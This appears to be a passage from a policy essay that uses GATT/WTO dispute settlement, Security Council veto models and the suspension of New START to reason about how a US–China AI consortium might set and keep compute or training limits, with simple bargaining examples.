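Steinberg calls this "organized hypocrisy", because equal rules give unequal results. He argues that strong states keep the rules partly because open discussion shows them what other countries will accept. *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (Steinberg 2009) describes how disagreements between the United States and Europe, made worse by opposition from developing countries, brought the next round to a standstill. The two could push through a package they both wanted, but neither could easily do so alone. In an AI consortium, the United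 States and China might likewise be able to impose a joint decision on everyone else but have no way to settle their own disputes.

The political scientist Erik Voeten analysed a related problem in a 2001 model of the UN Security Council. In the model, one superpower can act outside the Council, alone or with allies. The other permanent members can veto a resolution, but this may not preserve the status quo, because the superpower may act anyway. They may therefore accept a compromise they like less than the status quo.

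In the earlier case, A wants a limit of 3, B wants 7, and their vetoes lock the limit at 5. Suppose A can leave and follow a limit of 3 alone, which would be as bad for B as a common limit of 3. By leaving, A would lose cooperation worth as much to it as one step in the limit. A prefers this to 5, which is two steps from what it wants, so B has to offer 4 or less to keep A in the consortium. If the lost cooperation were worth three steps, A's threat to leave would not be credible and the limit would stay at 5.

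The effect of a veto depends on what a rival would lose by ignoring it. Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize*, argues that governments have behaved as if using force without the Council's approval would harm them, at least since the Gulf War of 1991. He thinks they and their citizens look to the Council mainly for political reassurance about the consequences, and less for an independent judgement on whether the action is right. A consortium's approval might be valuable for the same reason. A government that trained a powerful model against the consortium's decision would alarm even countries that had no strong opinion about the method itself.

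### New START

New START shows that a government can suspend its participation in a treaty over a dispute the treaty doesn't cover. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and let them inspect each other's forces. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would stay within the warhead limit. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld data of its own. The treaty expired in February 2026.

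The treaty had a commission for discussing problems, but a better decision procedure there would probably have changed little, because Russia was willing to give up the treaty's inspections over an unrelated war, not a dispute about how to count warheads. An AI consortium would face the same danger if the United States and China quarrelled over Taiwan.

Expiry dates also weaken the incentive to obey. With a benefit of 10 a year and a δ of 0.8, a deal with no end date is worth 40, but one with three years left is worth only about 20. New START had three years left when Russia suspended it, and the two governments had already used the one extension it allowed. They could still have negotiated a successor, so the expiry date can't fully explain the suspension. Alexander cites the treaty's end as a reason for Plan A to finish its work within a decade or two, because a deal that achieved nothing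 for fifty years would probably collapse.

Russia's promise to keep to the warhead limits suggests that an agreed number can remain useful after cooperation has broken down. But without inspections, the United States had to rely more on its own intelligence to check whether Russia was keeping that promise.

### What a rule does without an enforcer

A decision procedure can affect what states do even if nobody can enforce it. Suppose that if either A or B rejected a decision, they would quarrel and end up at a limit of 5, and that each would consider the quarrel as bad as moving the limit one step further from what it wants. A would accept any limit up to 6, because 6 is three steps from what it wants, and a limit of 5 after a quarrel would be just as bad. B would accept any limit down to 4. So if the consortium chose 4, 5 or 6, its decision would stand without enforcement.

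Power determines the result of a quarrel, but the rule still determines which of several limits acceptable to both states is adopted. The more a quarrel would hurt them, the wider the range of limits they would accept. If a quarrel hurt each state as much as losing two steps, both would accept any decision from 3 to 7. If it hurt only as much as losing half a step, the range would shrink to between 4.5 and 5.5. A procedure therefore affects the decision most when both powers badly want to avoid a fight, and very little when one of them expects to win easily.

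For this to work, each state has to expect the other to treat the decision as final. A written rule gives them the same expectation. If B thinks A might reopen the question next month, B has less reason to accept 4 today.

A clear rule also makes a breach easier to see. In the example where staying is worth 40 to A and A loses 30 by obeying, A obeys because it expects the others to end the deal if it refuses. If the rule is so vague that A sees only a 50% chance of this, its expected loss from refusing is 20, and it refuses. A clear rule doesn't help if the others recognise the breach but responding would hurt them too much, as happened at the WTO.

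Finally, a ruling can leave less to bargain over. In July 2026 a WTO panel issued its report in China's case against Turkish measures on electric vehicles. According to the WTO, both countries then asked it to delay considering the report until 17 December while they continued to look for a solution. By then they knew what the panel had concluded about Turkey's measures.

### The case for leaving procedures loose

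*AI 2040* lets countries "muddle through", and GATT provides some evidence for this approach. In *Road from GATT to MTO*, written before the WTO existed, Patterson and Patterson explain that trade negotiators often cared more about getting signatures than about reaching a real understanding. They papered over their differences and hoped these would never matter or would be easier to settle later. The Pattersons, one of whom had been GATT's deputy director-general, also report that the organisation's heads distrusted legalism.

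GATT lasted almost half a century, and tariffs fell sharply under it. The legal scholar Robert Hudec found that nearly nine in ten valid complaints up to the end of the 1980s ended with the complaining country at least partly satisfied, even though the accused country could block a ruling. This figure can't be compared directly with the WTO's record, because meeting a deadline is a stricter test than partial satisfaction. But it shows that governments can settle many disputes without an automatic procedure.

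Loose terms can also make an agreement easier to keep. Kucik and colleagues argue that governments write ambiguous trade rules so they can protect an industry in a bad year without abandoning the deal. An AI treaty might need even more flexibility, because a detailed treaty could force members to follow a rule that had become foolish or dangerous.

GATT's record is weaker evidence for a consortium that has to stop dangerous work quickly. A trade dispute can last for years, and the loser can compensate the winner afterwards, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has spread. GATT's looseness also drove the United States to impose its own sanctions.

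The WTO's experience also suggests that combining vague rules with powerful judges is risky. The judges have to fill the gaps, and governments then accuse them of inventing obligations. A consortium could keep its safety standards flexible but specify who applies them, how long each ruling lasts, and what happens in the meantime. For example, a panel could ban a new method for six months and renew the ban only on fresh evidence. A government that lost would give up six months of work instead of permanently accepting the panel's interpretation. In the earlier example, cutting the loss from 30 to 20 would keep a state with a δ of 0.7 in the deal.
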